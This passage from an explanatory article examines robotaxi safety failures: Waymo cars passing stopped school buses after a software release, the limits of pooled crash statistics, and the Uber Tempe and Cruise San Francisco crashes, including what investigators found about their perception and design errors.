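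Combining software versions makes such changes even harder to detect. Vehicles drove about 18 million miles on the faulty release, or 7% of Waymo's total. At Waymo's overall rate, the expected number of serious crashes over that distance is 0.2. If the release had doubled the rate, the expected number would be 0.4, and the most likely count would still be zero. Waymo acknowledges that it combines releases because smaller groups would have less statistical power. It uses a separate safety case to make decisions about new releases.

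The bus cameras revealed the fault because they recorded a specific violation whether or not anybody got hurt. The district had installed them to monitor human drivers, so detecting the fault in a Waymo car did not depend on an engineer suspecting it first.

### Shift, perception and design

The published explanations do not establish that Waymo's cars learned a proxy goal. According to the recall document, Waymo designed the system to avoid blocking buses, and new predictions triggered that behavior at the wrong time, so two intended behaviors conflicted. The update changed what the planning functions received from the prediction function, so one could call it a distribution shift inside the software, even though the streets and buses had stayed the same.

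This explanation may not cover every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behavior, all between September 25 and November 14, although Austin alone had documented 19 passes by November 20. Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames. An obstructed view or a remote worker's mistake may also have caused individual incidents. Philip Koopman, an independent safety engineer, concludes that the recall did not fully address the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of its investigation.

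Investigators have published more complete technical explanations for two crashes involving other companies' vehicles. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* includes one from March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, and the software delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's weak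 safety procedures among the contributing factors.

The unstable classification was a perception failure, but the designers had also left out people who cross outside crosswalks, and more practice on the same roads would not necessarily have corrected that design error. The scene was ordinary for a city street at night, so the problem lay mainly in the designers' assumptions about what would happen there.

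In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reported in 2024 that the system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of where she was. The software was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact.

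Here a rare situation exposed errors in both perception and design. Pulling over is often a sensible fallback after a minor collision, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. Exponent's explanation does not depend on a learned proxy goal, because engineers had chosen the maneuver.

The Cruise case also shows how much regulators depend on companies to report incidents fully. Cruise omitted the dragging from its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A regulator relying on those reports alone would have known about the collision but not the maneuver that made it worse.

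### What fleet data can predict

A fleet in service operates in the deployment distribution, so once it has driven enough miles, its record gives a reliable rate for common outcomes under current conditions. The record can also reveal patterns that no single report would, such as Waymo cars stopping for a bus and then driving on too soon.

The rate applies less clearly when those conditions change. Waymo's current cities have no significant snowfall, so the 271 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about driving in snow. The company plans to expand to about two dozen more cities, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo argues that good results in service build confidence that its approval process will also work in new areas. Those results are reasonable support for the process, but it also approved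 the August release.

NHTSA's reporting order for automated vehicles covers crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone may never appear in the data. Before outsiders could calculate how often this happens when cars encounter school buses, companies would also have to report serious traffic violations and the number of opportunities to commit them.

Explaining why a car kept driving requires more than complete counts. NHTSA also asked Waymo for video of each incident, the system's planned paths and predictions for other road users, and an explanation of each decision that led to a potential violation. With these records, engineers could run a paired test in simulation, replaying an encounter with only the old prediction method restored. If the car then remained stopped, that would support Waymo's explanation for that encounter.
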